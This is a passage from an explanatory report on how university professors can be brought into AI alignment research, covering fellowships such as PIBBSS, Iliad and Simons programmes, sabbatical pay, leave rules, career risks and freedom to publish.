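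MATS's *Fernando Rosas*, a profile from his time with PIBBSS, says he had recently moved his research fully to AI safety. He kept his post, and in a later profile on an alignment forum he still describes himself as an assistant professor at Sussex and a research fellow at Oxford and Imperial College, though he lists an organisation called XOR Labs first. He had already changed fields once, so he may have been more ready than most academics to do so again. But the retreat seems to have mattered, because he says he had looked at the field before and not found a way in.

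Adam Shai was a neuroscientist with a PhD from Caltech and over a decade of research on how brains produce intelligent behaviour, most recently at Stanford. As an affiliate, he applied computational mechanics to AI models, and he did not go back to his old job. Computational mechanics is a theory, developed mostly by physicists, of how to predict a process whose inner state is hidden.

Suppose a machine moves between three hidden states and prints a letter at each step. Someone trying to predict the next letter can keep a probability for each state and update all three after every letter. Because the probabilities add up to 1, each set of three is a point in a triangle, and over time the points form a pattern that can be calculated in advance. Shai and colleagues trained a small language model only to predict the next letter from such a machine, and found this pattern in the model's internal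 activity.

The experiment is a good example of what an outsider can contribute. PIBBSS complained that many interpretability researchers label what they find inside models without trying hard enough to prove the labels wrong. Shai's theory made a precise prediction that could have failed. The data were far simpler than human language, though, and a model's beliefs about a three-state machine are very different from its beliefs about the people supervising it.

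PIBBSS reported that its engineering support had greatly improved the quality and speed of Shai's experiments. He went on to found Simplex, which pursues the same research and has since become part of Astera, a science nonprofit. He also began supervising MATS scholars.

PIBBSS had six affiliates when it featured both men in an appeal for donations, and it probably picked its best examples. Their cases still show that the programme could support an academic who kept a university post and one who left to start something new.

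Two other professors did the shorter fellowship. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, used it in 2023 to begin a paper on how courts could make AI developers liable for catastrophic risks. By early 2026 he was still at Touro and had also become a senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI. In a testimonial on PrincInt's *Connecting scientists with an AI safety use-inspiration*, he says the organisation gave him his start in AI safety. Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor of mathematics, spent his 2024 fellowship using geometric analysis to study why neural networks do well on examples they have not seen. He planned to direct some of his students towards related problems afterwards.

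Weil and Liokumovich got into the field in about three months, for less than an affiliate costs. The affiliate programme is closed to new entrants, so a professor interested in PrincInt would now also have to enter through the fellowship. The 2026 summer fellowship ran from June to September, so many American professors would have needed permission to miss the first weeks of term.

### Six weeks with Iliad

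PrincInt ran a still shorter residency with Iliad, an organisation for applied mathematics in alignment. It took place from 5 January to 13 February 2026 at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office for safety researchers. According to PIBBSS and Iliad's *Research Residency 2026*, residents received $6,000 to $15,000, depending on seniority. The dates overlapped with the start of the spring term, but exceptional applicants could take part remotely to combine the residency with an existing academic post.

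The programme was mainly for PhD and postdoctoral researchers in mathematics, physics and theoretical computer science, but it welcomed people with much more experience and offered to adjust their work and pay. Each resident spent six weeks working with a mentor on a topic such as debate between AI systems, hidden backdoors or heuristic arguments, with the aim of finishing with a research proposal. Iliad would then help the resident submit it to funders, including Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute, for another 6 to 24 months of support. Because the residency was meant to lead to a larger grant, the obvious measure of its success is how many proposals were funded.

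Neither organisation has published that number, and they replaced the residency before they could have known it. Iliad had announced the replacements, a taught course and a separate research fellowship, before applications closed on 9 March, 24 days after the residents finished. Even the Long-Term Future Fund typically took longer than that to answer an application. Poor results with funders were probably not the reason for the change, since Iliad calls the residency a pilot that "evolved" into the two new programmes.

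Six weeks was probably too short. Iliad said the new fellowship would last three months to give participants adequate time to produce substantial research. In six weeks, a mathematician new to alignment had to learn the field, choose a problem, make some progress on it and write a proposal. Separating the teaching from the research also let Iliad choose different people for each.

The course, the Iliad Intensive, normally lasts four weeks and covers about one topic a day, including reinforcement learning, the internals of neural networks and scalable oversight. Iliad accepted 16 of 40 applicants for April 2026 and paid each $5,000 for travel and housing. The entry requirements were low by a professor's standards. An organiser told someone with three undergraduate courses and some private study that they would probably have got in. An established mathematician might find some of the exercises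 easy, but most of the alignment material would be as new to them as to the students.

The fellowship is closer to what the residency offered. The Effective Altruism opportunities board lists a travel and housing allowance of $6,000 a month for autumn 2026, and the same aim of finding 6 to 24 months of further funding. Iliad says fellows can also drop in on the course's lectures, so they can fill gaps in their knowledge without giving up a month of research.

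The new programmes are less convenient for professors. The allowance does not rise with seniority, so someone on unpaid leave would need other income. The first versions were also entirely in person, without the remote option that had let academics keep up their duties at home. The summer fellowship, from June to August, avoided most of the teaching year, but Iliad has since added cohorts that start in October, November and December 2026, because it wants to bring people into the field as quickly as possible. The last two run until February and March 2027, so a professor who joined either would need both autumn and spring free of teaching.

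## Who pays for the time away

Iliad's allowance of $6,000 a month would be a raise for many postdocs but a pay cut for many professors. The size of the cut depends on how much the professor's home institution keeps paying.

### A professor on $150,000

The professor in this example has tenure at an American university, earns $150,000 for the academic year and wants to spend twelve months on alignment. The salary covers nine months of work, and the professor has no other income in the summer. The university offers a year's sabbatical at half pay, a term's sabbatical at full pay, or unpaid leave. Hosts that pay do so for all twelve months, at full-time rates. All figures are before tax and exclude benefits.

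The example uses the stipend of $6,000 to $10,000 a month that PrincInt lists for affiliates. The residency pays MATS's range of $155,000 to $285,000. The company pays $1 million, including shares, roughly what an ordinary researcher at a leading AI company earns according to Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026). The unpaid visit lasts six months on Constellation's terms, and the free housing is worth $24,000 if a similar place would rent for $4,000 a month. Buying out a course costs 12.5% of salary, or $18,750 before benefits.

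| Arrangement | University pays professor | Host or funder pays | Change in professor's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyout of two courses | $150,000 | $37,500, to the university | None |
| Full-year sabbatical at half pay | $75,000 | Nothing | −$75,000 |
| The same sabbatical with an unpaid visit | $75,000 | Housing worth $24,000 | −$75,000 |
| Unpaid leave with a stipend | Nothing | $72,000 to $120,000 | −$78,000 to −$30,000 |
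| Half-pay sabbatical with a stipend, total capped at normal salary | $75,000 to $30,000 | $72,000 to $120,000 | −$3,000 to none |
| Unpaid leave with a residency salary | Nothing | $155,000 to $285,000 | +$5,000 to +$135,000 |
| Unpaid leave at an AI company | Nothing | About $1 million | About +$850,000 |

A professor who takes unpaid leave on the lowest stipend is slightly worse off than on a half-pay sabbatical with no stipend. Adding that stipend to the sabbatical pay would bring the professor nearly back to full salary. Free housing on an unpaid visit helps less than it might seem, because it mostly offsets the cost of a second home while the professor keeps paying for the first.

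The gap varies a lot between universities. Under the University of Arizona's *Sabbatical Leave Policy*, a full-year sabbatical pays three-fifths of salary, so the professor would lose $60,000. At Toronto, which pays 87.5%, the professor would lose $18,750. The gap is larger for scientists who normally pay themselves from grants in the summer, since two months at the professor's usual monthly rate would add about $33,000.

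A buyout doesn't change the professor's income, but it is an expensive way to buy time. The Long-Term Future Fund's grant to Petersen came to roughly $10,500 a course, a little over half the $18,750 in the example. At 12.5% of salary, $10,500 would correspond to a salary of $84,000, so Niagara may have charged a share of a lower salary or only the cost of a replacement teacher. Petersen estimated that a course off freed about 90 hours, which would cost about $208 each at the example's price.

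For $75,000, a funder could instead cover the missing pay in the half-pay sabbatical. Two fifteen-week semesters of full-time work come to 1,200 hours. A professor who normally spends 40% of the job on research would have spent 480 of those hours on it anyway, so the sabbatical adds 720 research hours at about $104 each. That is half the hourly price of the buyout in the example and slightly less than Petersen's. But a professor can arrange a buyout without waiting to become eligible for a sabbatical.

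### University limits on outside pay

The University of Colorado Boulder, like Michigan, caps a professor's income on sabbatical. Under its *Compensation During Sabbatical*, a professor who takes one semester at full pay may not receive any additional salary. One who takes two semesters at half pay may accept a part-time salary or a fellowship, as long as the total does not exceed the normal academic-year salary. If outside funding would push the total over that limit, the university reduces its own share.

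Under Boulder's rules, the professor in the example could accept $75,000 from a host without losing any university pay. A stipend of $10,000 a month would come to $120,000, so the university would cut its contribution to $30,000. The professor would receive $150,000 in either case, and the additional $45,000 from the host would in effect go to the university.

Even MATS's lowest full-time salary would exceed the cap. At half-time, that salary would be $77,500, and Boulder would have to reduce its own payment by only $2,500.

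Universities set such limits because sabbatical pay is meant to support research, and they have little interest in subsidising a second job. But the limits make generous hosts less helpful, since a host that offers more than the salary gap mostly saves the university money. Hosts can sometimes avoid this by paying expenses instead of salary. Bloomsburg University subtracts travel and relocation costs when it calculates its cap, according to *Outside Remuneration During Leaves of Absence with Pay (Sabbatical Leaves)*. A relocation payment like the one MATS offers might therefore not reduce a Bloomsburg professor's sabbatical pay.

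Professors at Bloomsburg also need written approval to accept outside employment during a sabbatical. Without it, the university changes the whole sabbatical to leave without pay. The professor in the example could lose $75,000 by accepting an undeclared fellowship worth $20,000.

A funder can also send the money through the university. The University of Illinois System's *Supplemental Funds to Sabbatical Leave* allows a professor on half pay to draw up to the other half of their normal salary from a grant that the university administers. Filling the $75,000 gap this way would cost a funder $82,500, including the 10% for indirect costs that Open Philanthropy used to allow, plus any benefits. The professor has to declare the arrangement in the sabbatical application, so the funder needs to decide before the university does.

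Other universities are less strict. The University of Maryland, Baltimore, lets professors accept fellowships and other payments related to their sabbatical project on top of their university pay, if the president or a delegate approves. In return, they ordinarily agree to come back for at least one academic year. UC Santa Cruz's *Campus Academic Personnel Manual* allows professors on sabbatical the same amount of outside professional work as at other times, which is at most 39 days in the academic year. That would allow about a day a week at an AI company, but not a full-time job.

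### Costs that the salary figure hides

Professors usually keep their health insurance on sabbatical, but on unpaid leave they may have to pay the full premium themselves. If family cover costs $25,000 a year and the university normally puts 10% of salary into the professor's pension, unpaid leave could cost the professor another $40,000. With the lowest stipend in the table, the total loss would then be $118,000.

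MATS's health insurance removes the larger of these costs, but MATS does not promise to contribute to its American residents' retirement plan. A professor paid at the bottom of MATS's range could therefore gain $5,000 in salary but lose $15,000 in pension contributions.

Moving a family can cost more than the salary gap. If a partner who earns $80,000 has to stop working for half the year, the household loses $40,000. Nine months of rent at $4,000 a month adds $36,000, though renting out the family's home would recover some of that. Together with the salary lost on a half-pay sabbatical, these costs come to $151,000, slightly more than the professor's full salary. Few professors could afford to spend that much on a year in a field they may not like.

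Timing also matters to families. MAISI's first semester and MATS's first residencies start in the middle of the American school year, so parents would have to move their children twice in one year or live apart from them. Some families will prefer a summer visit over any longer arrangement.

Many professors would think of the cost of their doctoral students before their own salary. Existing grants can keep paying students during a leave, but a professor who spends the year learning alignment may not apply for new ones. If each student costs $60,000 a year in stipend, tuition and insurance, three would cost $180,000 a year. The bill could be much larger for a laboratory scientist, while a philosopher may have none because the department often pays students to teach.

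### How other sciences close the gap

The Simons Foundation's *Simons Fellows in Mathematics* program pays for a second term of sabbatical when a mathematician's university pays for one. The university must fully pay for at least half of the year, and the fellowship covers up to 50% of the academic-year salary, with a maximum of $125,000 for salary and benefits.

For the professor in the example, the university would pay $75,000 for the first term and the Simons Foundation $75,000 for the second, which closes the gap. If benefits add 30%, the foundation would pay $97,500 for salary and benefits. The foundation also offers up to $10,000 for expenses such as housing, family travel and childcare, and gives the university another 20% of these amounts for overhead. The year would cost the foundation at most $129,000.

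The foundation expects to award up to 50 fellowships in the current round. Fifty fellowships at the maximum of $162,000 each would cost $8.1 million, less than Coefficient Giving's first grant to MAISI. A similar fund for alignment could let professors choose their host, or stay at home and work with colleagues elsewhere. The Survival and Flourishing Fund did much the same on a small scale when it paid for Petersen's extra semester of sabbatical in 2021–22.

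Some of the Simons rules would suit an alignment fund. Fellows must keep their tenured post through the leave and for the following term. The money cannot raise their pay above the university rate, so they get a full salary but have no financial reason to stay away. The foundation will also announce its decisions by the end of January, and leaves start in July at the earliest, so departments have more time to plan than they do with MATS.

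A mathematician could apply for a Simons fellowship to work on alignment, since applied mathematicians in mathematics departments are eligible. But the foundation judges applicants partly on their accomplishments over the previous five years and the likely scientific impact of the leave, so someone continuing a proven research programme may look like a safer choice than someone about to change subject. The fellowship also does not pay students or research staff, so a professor with a large group would still need other funding for them.

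Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the American nuclear weapons laboratory in California, makes a much smaller offer that fits into the summer. Its *Faculty Mini-Sabbatical Program* pays visiting professors $15,000 a month for one to three months, including $2,000 towards housing, and the host group covers travel. A staff scientist has to sponsor each visitor, who works on site as a temporary employee. The laboratory intends the programme for exchanging knowledge and starting collaborations, not for supporting specific research.

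Without the housing money, Livermore pays about 78% of the $16,700 a month that the professor in the example earns during the academic year. But the professor would otherwise earn nothing in the summer, so a three-month visit would add $45,000 to the family's income without requiring a sabbatical. PrincInt's 2026 summer fellowship paid $12,000 for three months, plus housing support. That is a reasonable stipend for a doctoral student, but a professor with other summer offers would have little reason to accept it.

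Livermore's model could work well for people who only want to find out whether alignment suits them. Thirty professors could spend three months at an alignment organisation on Livermore's terms for $1.35 million, plus travel. They would know by the end whether a longer leave was worth asking for, though they would not get far with a new research project in that time.

### What AI companies pay

Epoch AI's figure of about $1 million is a rough estimate based on pay reports from mid-level researchers at OpenAI. The most sought-after researchers earn more than $30 million. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025. That average includes people who are not researchers, and a few very large packages can raise it. Neither Epoch AI's estimate nor this average measures what companies pay alignment researchers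 in particular, or professors who come for a year.

The difference is much smaller over a longer period and a wider range of companies. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States to government employment records. Academics who moved permanently to industry earned 63% more than similar people who changed jobs within academia. For someone on $150,000, that would mean about $245,000, which is within MATS's range. But the best-paid 1% already earned $1.94 million in industry in 2021, compared with $392,000 in academia (both in 2015 dollars).

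A professor who goes for a single year may receive much less than the headline figure, because much of it is in shares. Suppose the $1 million consists of $300,000 in cash and $700,000 in shares. If the professor leaves before any shares vest, the gain over the university salary falls from $850,000 to $150,000. According to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, OpenAI has shortened the wait for new employees' shares to vest, which makes a short stay more rewarding.

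### Whether high pay brings people in or keeps them there

High pay clearly makes it easier to try the work. It covers the rent, the partner's lost income and the insurance, so a professor does not need savings to go. Before tax, an extra $850,000 would replace the missing salary in eleven half-pay sabbaticals. A professor who went home after one good year could afford to work on alignment for a long time without asking for a grant.

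But the same professor would give up $850,000 for every further year at the university. Someone who joined out of curiosity may find that their family has become used to the money. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most of his colleagues on leave at AI companies to stay in industry, mainly because of computing power, as Zhang Yaqi reported in the Chinese-language article *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*. He said it would be very hard to give up a company's resources and return to research with poorly equipped graduate students.

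If Gonzalez is right, lower salaries alone would not bring many of these professors back. His argument applies less to philosophers and pure mathematicians, so money may be a larger part of what a company offers them. Companies are recruiting such people too. Tiku reported that Google and Anthropic had hired three well-known economics professors since May (*Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, 2026). At Stanford's business school, where two professors are away this year, the dean told a reporter that she worries about losing faculty to AI companies (The News International, *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI*, 2026).

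The available figures cannot separate the effect of pay from that of better research conditions. The Chinese technology site ifanr reported in *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026) that about 70% of the AI researchers who moved from universities to companies were still in industry five years later. Most of them had probably resigned their university posts, so professors on leave might return more often. The people who accept the highest offers may also have already wanted to leave.

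If a host wants professors to try alignment and then return to their universities, the best salary is probably close to what they already earn, with separate money for moving, insurance and students. The professor in the example needs about $75,000 to make up for a half-pay sabbatical and perhaps another $75,000 to bring a family. A salary far above their current one would attract some people who would otherwise refuse, but it would also make returning look like a sacrifice.

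Part-time work also keeps professors attached to their universities. According to Fortune (2025), companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind used to let established academics keep at least part of their university appointments, so they could go on teaching and supervising students. Some professors told the magazine that these arrangements were as common as ever. Bari, of NYU, thought they had declined because companies were competing so hard for talent.

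## Career risk, independence and the way back

Professors who can afford a year in alignment may still risk their reputations by taking it. Promotion committees and funders judge them largely by their publications and citations, and a first paper in a new subject may be harder to publish and attract fewer citations. No one has measured this risk well for alignment, but several studies have looked at what happens when scientists in general change research direction.

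### What scientists lose by changing subject

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, studied 1.7 million patents and about 26 million papers published over five decades. For each paper, they counted how often it cites each journal, did the same for the author's earlier work, and defined the size of the "pivot" as 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two lists of counts. A pivot of 0 means the researcher cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and a pivot of 1 means the two lists have no journals in common. Someone who used to cite journals A and B equally and now cites B and C equally has made a pivot of 0.5. A geometer's first alignment paper would probably score close to 1.

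Hill and colleagues found that papers further from a researcher's earlier work were highly cited much less often. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. Papers far from a researcher's earlier subject were also less likely to be published in a journal.

People who change subject may differ from those who don't, since some move because their old line of research has dried up and might have done badly in any subject. Hill and colleagues therefore compared papers by the same researcher, and looked at events outside researchers' control that made them move. For example, when a journal retracts a paper, researchers who had built on it may have to find something else to work on. COVID-19 drew many scientists into an unfamiliar subject at once. Papers about the disease were cited a lot, but those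 whose authors had moved furthest from their earlier work were cited less than the rest. The penalty for changing subject is therefore unlikely to arise only because weaker researchers are more likely to move.

In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a reviewer of an earlier version of the study praised its data but suggested that the timing of rewards or changes in journals' preferences might explain some of the penalty. The reviewer also thought the study had neglected the benefits of pivoting. Timing could matter a great deal for alignment, where a theoretical result may have few readers until someone builds a system it applies to.

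Experienced scientists may have less to lose by switching topics. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* reports that the most productive tenth of scientists switched less than average in the first twelve years of their careers, but more than average later. That doesn't show that switching made them productive, since a senior professor with a large group can keep an old subject going while starting a new one. In biomedicine, according to *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent*, researchers who became one standard deviation more specialised received about 26% more citations per paper. This advantage shrank with age but never became a disadvantage.

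*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that PhD applicants who had moved further from their earlier discipline were less likely to get a place and less likely to graduate, but those who enrolled published as much as other students and received as many citations. It did not find the pattern that supporters of outsiders sometimes describe, in which a few big successes make up for many failures. These applicants were beginners who had to satisfy a new department, so they are a poor guide to what a tenured mathematician could do. But their difficulties came from admissions and degree requirements, not from how other researchers received their papers. An assistant professor may likewise have more to fear from a promotion committee than from readers.

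### How much money it takes to move them

In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) asked what it would take to get scientists to change direction. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds most of its research through open competitions, but it sometimes invites applications on a particular subject and sets money aside for them. Myers measured how closely each invitation matched a scientist's earlier papers and looked at who applied.

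The similarity measure comes from software that the National Library of Medicine uses to find related articles. Each topic j in a document a has a weight w_ja, which rises with how often the topic comes up in the document and falls with how common it is in the literature. The similarity of documents a and b is the sum of w_ja × w_jb over all topics, so two papers that both discuss a rare virus count as closer than two that both discuss cancer.

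Scientists cared about money, but far more about staying close to what they knew. To get them to accept a subject one standard deviation less similar to their own, NIH would have had to offer about four times as much in expected funding. The working paper's abstract, reproduced in the economics blog Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this at an extra $1 million a year. The effect of similarity was concentrated among the closest matches. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

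One standard deviation is a small step. In an online appendix, Myers imagines a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Three possible next projects, about one standard deviation apart, are a dengue vaccine in the same animals, a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, and a new way to monitor genetic changes in viruses. All three are still virology. Alignment is too far from geometry or neuroscience for anyone to sensibly extend the estimate to that move.

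Some of the cost would also be lower for theorists. Myers attributes part of it to equipment, since a piece of laboratory apparatus often costs more than $100,000, and a philosopher has no such equipment to replace. The rest comes from knowledge and preferences, which philosophers have too. The estimate is also an average over scientists who mostly had no particular wish to move, whereas a residency with ten places needs only ten people who want to.

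The result fits Aaronson's decision, in which a suitable technical question mattered more than money. A host that can state a problem in the terms of a professor's field reduces how far the professor's research has to shift, which may work better than raising the salary. But money is still useful, since Myers also found that more productive scientists tended to pursue the targeted grants, and that this may have more than offset the extra cost of attracting them.

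Neither study can show whether a professor would do useful work in alignment. Citations measure attention from other researchers, and a paper can attract plenty of it without making any AI system safer. An evaluation that leads a company to delay a dangerous model might have only a handful of citations or remain confidential. The studies are more informative about careers, because committees look at citations. A professor's first few alignment papers will probably count for less than the papers that led to their current post.

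### A year under a mentor: the Pivot Fellowship

David Spergel, the president of the Simons Foundation, is more hopeful about changing fields. "Scientists who move into new fields have had outsize impact," he said when the foundation announced the first recipients of its Pivot Fellowship, which pays established scientists to spend a year learning a new discipline (Simons Foundation, 2022). That can be true of the scientists people remember even if the average move goes badly. The fellowship tries to improve the odds by giving each newcomer a mentor.

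The fellowship pays a full academic-year salary and $10,000 for research and travel, and gives the mentor a research fund of $50,000. Fellow and mentor apply separately, and the foundation considers the mentor's suitability as well as the fellow's record. For a professor earning $150,000, the year would cost the foundation up to about $252,000 before benefits, including the 20% it allows for indirect costs. The mentor's fund gives an expert an incentive to take the newcomer seriously, which a stipend at most alignment hosts does not.

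The Simons Foundation's *Pivot Fellowship* (2026) requires fellows to hold a faculty post or its equivalent, and their institution must approve a full year of leave. Afterwards they may be able to apply for up to $1.5 million over five years to continue in the new field. Earlier rounds spread the same maximum over three years. This grant may matter more than the fellowship to a professor returning to a department where nobody else works in the new field.

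The programme is still running. The foundation chose seven fellows in 2022, seven in 2023 and eight in its fourth class, announced in November 2025 (Simons Foundation, 2025). It closed applications for the next round on 14 May 2026 and promised decisions in the autumn.

An alignment researcher could probably qualify as a mentor, but the newcomer would have to describe the subject carefully because the new discipline must belong to mathematics or one of six natural sciences. Computer science is not on the list, although computer scientists may apply to move into a listed field. Philosophers, economists and lawyers cannot apply. There is some precedent for machine learning projects. Albert Keung, a biological engineer in the first class, spent his year on interpretable models with Cynthia Rudin of Duke University, and Julia Hsu, another fellow in that class, applied machine learning to materials.

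The fellows who spoke at an April 2026 meeting had already produced results, according to the Simons Foundation (2026). Axel Saenz Rodriguez, a pure mathematician at Oregon State University, moved into the physics of magnetic materials. He built a simplified model of one such material and derived a formula for how the frequency of its magnetic waves changes as the surrounding field strengthens. Lau and Irving want simplified models of that kind for alignment.

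Saket Navlakha of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory treated the immune system as a learning problem. The thymus exposes developing T cells to fragments of the body's own proteins and eliminates the cells that react. Navlakha estimated that there are about 425,000 such fragments and that each cell encounters between 20,000 and 200,000 of them, so the body has to generalise from a sample, as a trained model does. In his simulations, exposure to 5 to 15% of the fragments was enough to reduce autoimmune damage by almost 90%.

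Both men used methods they already knew to study a question their mentors understood. This is encouraging for mentored moves, though speakers at a funder's own meeting are likely to be among its better examples. In its announcements, the foundation doesn't say how many fellows won the larger grant or went back to their old subject.

Some researchers never meant to leave their original field. When UC Santa Cruz reported that the astronomer Xavier Prochaska would spend his fellowship on oceanography, he said he was "not going to drop astronomy yet". MATS might have hesitated over that answer, because it wants professors who are committed to reorienting their work.

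### How long a university will hold a post

The right to return usually expires. Under the University of Texas System's *Rules and Regulations of the Board of Regents*, a president can approve one year of unpaid leave and then a second. A third consecutive year is possible only for listed reasons and needs approval from the system's central administration. UT Austin's *Faculty Leave* also limits the second year to health, further study, and public service or other activity that reflects credit on the university and makes the person more useful to it afterwards.

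A year spent on AI safety could meet that last condition, though a department might be harder to persuade that a year building products for the same company met it. Aaronson's two years at OpenAI ended when an ordinary unpaid leave from Austin would have become hard to extend. He had kept part of his time for the university, so different terms may have applied to him, but such a deadline gives a professor a reason to decide whether to return.

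The University of California is stricter. Its manual for academic staff, the *APM*, limits unpaid leave of this type to one year unless the law requires more. A Berkeley professor who wanted a two-year residency at MATS would have to combine unpaid leave with another kind of leave or resign. In Canada, Western University's *Leave of Absence* rules allow most faculty no more than 24 months away in any seven years and require two years of full-time service between leaves, though the provost can make exceptions. Limits like these would have forced Bowman to choose between Anthropic and NYU some time ago.

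A professor can sometimes get around the limits on leave by going away more than once. UT Austin has no university-wide cap on nonconsecutive leaves, although a chair or dean may impose one. The University of Toronto has a procedure for splitting a research leave into two halves, but service towards the next leave normally starts only when both halves are over. Someone unsure about alignment could try it during the first half, then return to their university before deciding how to use the second.

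The university has to agree first. The University of Waterloo considers whether the leave would benefit the institution as well as the professor, and whether someone can cover the professor's teaching and other duties. Large departments can arrange cover more easily. A mathematics department's only probabilist may need a colleague to agree to teach probability before spending a year at MAISI.

### Tenure, grants and students

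At UT Austin, any unpaid time off in an autumn or spring semester stops an assistant professor's tenure clock for the whole year. This is more protective than the American Association of University Professors' default, which counts a year of scholarly leave toward the tenure clock. But the extra time helps only if the people judging the case understand why it was given. The University of Waterloo's *Extension Clause to tenure Clock* provides a paragraph for departments to include in letters asking outside referees to judge the candidate as if the probation had been the usual four or five years, with the same expectations for teaching and scholarship.

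That wording suits its example, a period when the person was not working. A professor who spent the year on alignment was working, and may have produced a set of tests, a technical report or a long post on a research forum. A referee who ignores these will think the professor produced nothing that year, and one who compares them with the papers expected from a normal year may think the professor produced too little. The 2023 philosophers mostly avoided this problem because they could publish in their own field's journals. Other assistant professors could ask the department to record in the leave agreement which kinds of output it will count, and to include someone from AI safety among the referees.

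Tenure doesn't protect a professor's grants, and a leave can hurt the chances of renewal even after the professor returns. NIH grants run for a fixed period, after which the scientist can apply for continued funding. Someone who spends the last year of a grant on alignment will have fewer new results to show than competing applicants, and in a laboratory a failed renewal can mean losing a technician who took years to train. It is usually safer to take the leave just after a grant is renewed.

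Doctoral students can't easily wait for a supervisor to return from leave. A fourth-year student needs comments on thesis drafts and then letters of recommendation, and a new student may need to change supervisor. Professors planning a leave can stop recruiting a year or two ahead, but if they stop for long they have less to return to, as Bowman did. Aaronson's solution, keeping a fixed share of his time for the university, seems better for everyone except hosts that require full-time work.

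### Whether a professor should keep the post

Programmes differ in how much commitment they ask for. Meridian welcomes people who want to add AI safety to their existing work, while Constellation wants people full-time.

One reason to let people keep their posts is that it helps recruitment. A 45-year-old professor with tenure, a mortgage and children at school may refuse to resign for a field that might not suit them, but agree to go for a year. Professors who return can also involve their students in alignment research, and universities train most new researchers. Aaronson in Texas and Levine at Cornell now supervise alignment projects by students who might never have applied to a safety organisation.

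The opposing argument is that AI is moving too fast for this. A newcomer spends months learning the field and leaves soon after becoming useful. Back home, teaching and committees fill the week, the researcher's knowledge of current models goes out of date, and alignment becomes a side interest. Iliad's switch from a six-week residency to a longer fellowship supports the complaint about short stays.

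As a rough calculation, suppose it takes six months to learn the field. Over six years, a professor who resigns to work on alignment full-time contributes 5.5 productive years. One who works on it full-time for a year, then returns home and gives it a quarter of their time, contributes 1.75. A funder would need about three professors who return to match one who resigns. If only the next two years matter, the figures are 1.5 and 0.75, and two who return are enough.

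A belief that time is short is a much stronger reason to avoid brief visits and slow teaching than to demand resignations, because even people who resign would not have long to contribute. A three-month visitor who then dropped the subject would contribute nothing, however much time is left. Hosts in a hurry could gain more by using a good mentor and a well-chosen problem to cut the learning period from six months to three than by insisting that people give up tenure.

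Counting students shifts the answer the other way. Two doctoral students who each worked on alignment for four years under a returning professor would add eight years of research, although some of that time would go to learning. Most of the research would come too late for someone who expects the decisive period to be over in two years. The most doubtful assumption is that the professor would spend a quarter of their time on alignment, since they could easily spend none.

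It is also hard to tell how many professors would refuse to come without the option to return. Hosts could ask applicants whether they would resign their posts to come, and compare the answers with what they later do. Until somebody does this, it seems wise to offer some places that require resignation and others that allow people to return. Requiring everyone to resign would exclude some people the field wants, while Anthropic would have lost the leader of one of its alignment groups if everyone had been required to return.

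### Freedom to publish and speak

Researchers with a post to return to can also disagree with their host more easily. Someone whose income, health insurance and visa all depend on one company has a lot to lose by criticising it. A tenured professor on leave can return to their university, though perhaps not until the next term.

Company contracts can still limit what a visitor says. A theorist can work under a nondisclosure agreement like Aaronson's, which kept him from discussing the newest models. The same agreement would be more restrictive for someone who tests models, because the findings most worth publishing may be about an unreleased system.

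University rules also continue to apply during leave. Faculty on unpaid leave from the University of California, for example, must still follow its policies on intellectual property, conflicts of interest and the use of university resources. A company may want to own everything its employees invent, so both employers could have a claim to a training method that a professor devises there. Ownership is much easier to settle before the work is done.

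A dispute at OpenAI shows how unclear the limits can be. In October 2026 the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. The three reject this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

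Outsiders can't tell from these accounts which is right. Either version suggests that a visitor could lose the job for discussing unfinished work with colleagues elsewhere, as academics are used to doing. A professor going to an AI company could ask for a written list of the outside people and organisations they may talk to, and the name of someone who can approve exceptions quickly. A right to publish after a fixed review period, with objections limited to security and trade secrets, would also help.

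Nonprofit hosts have fewer secrets, but many of them share a funder. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has paid for MAISI, the philosophers' fellowship, Liu's buyouts, Levine's research and Aaronson's group in Texas. It may be tolerant, since it has supported both Gallow's criticism of a well-known argument for AI risk and Petersen's theoretical work. Still, a researcher who depends entirely on its grants has few alternatives if it loses interest in a subject. A university salary gives professors some independence from the AI safety field as well as from the companies.

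### Where people ended up

Eighteen of the researchers described above had faculty posts or long research records and either used one of these arrangements to work on alignment or AI safety more broadly, or received money for such work. The table groups them by what happened to their home posts.

| Outcome | Researchers |
|---|---|
| Kept the same university post or returned to it, and still work on AI safety at least part of the time | Aaronson, Duvenaud, Gal, Kirk-Giannini, Levine, Petersen, Rosas, Sharadin, Weil |
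| Changed university or lost the institute they came from, and still work on AI | Gallow, Goldstein, Krueger |
| Still hold a senior job at the host and a university title | Bowman, Summerfield |
| Left to start a new organisation | Shai |
| Too early to tell, or no public record | Liokumovich, Liu, Tsimerman |

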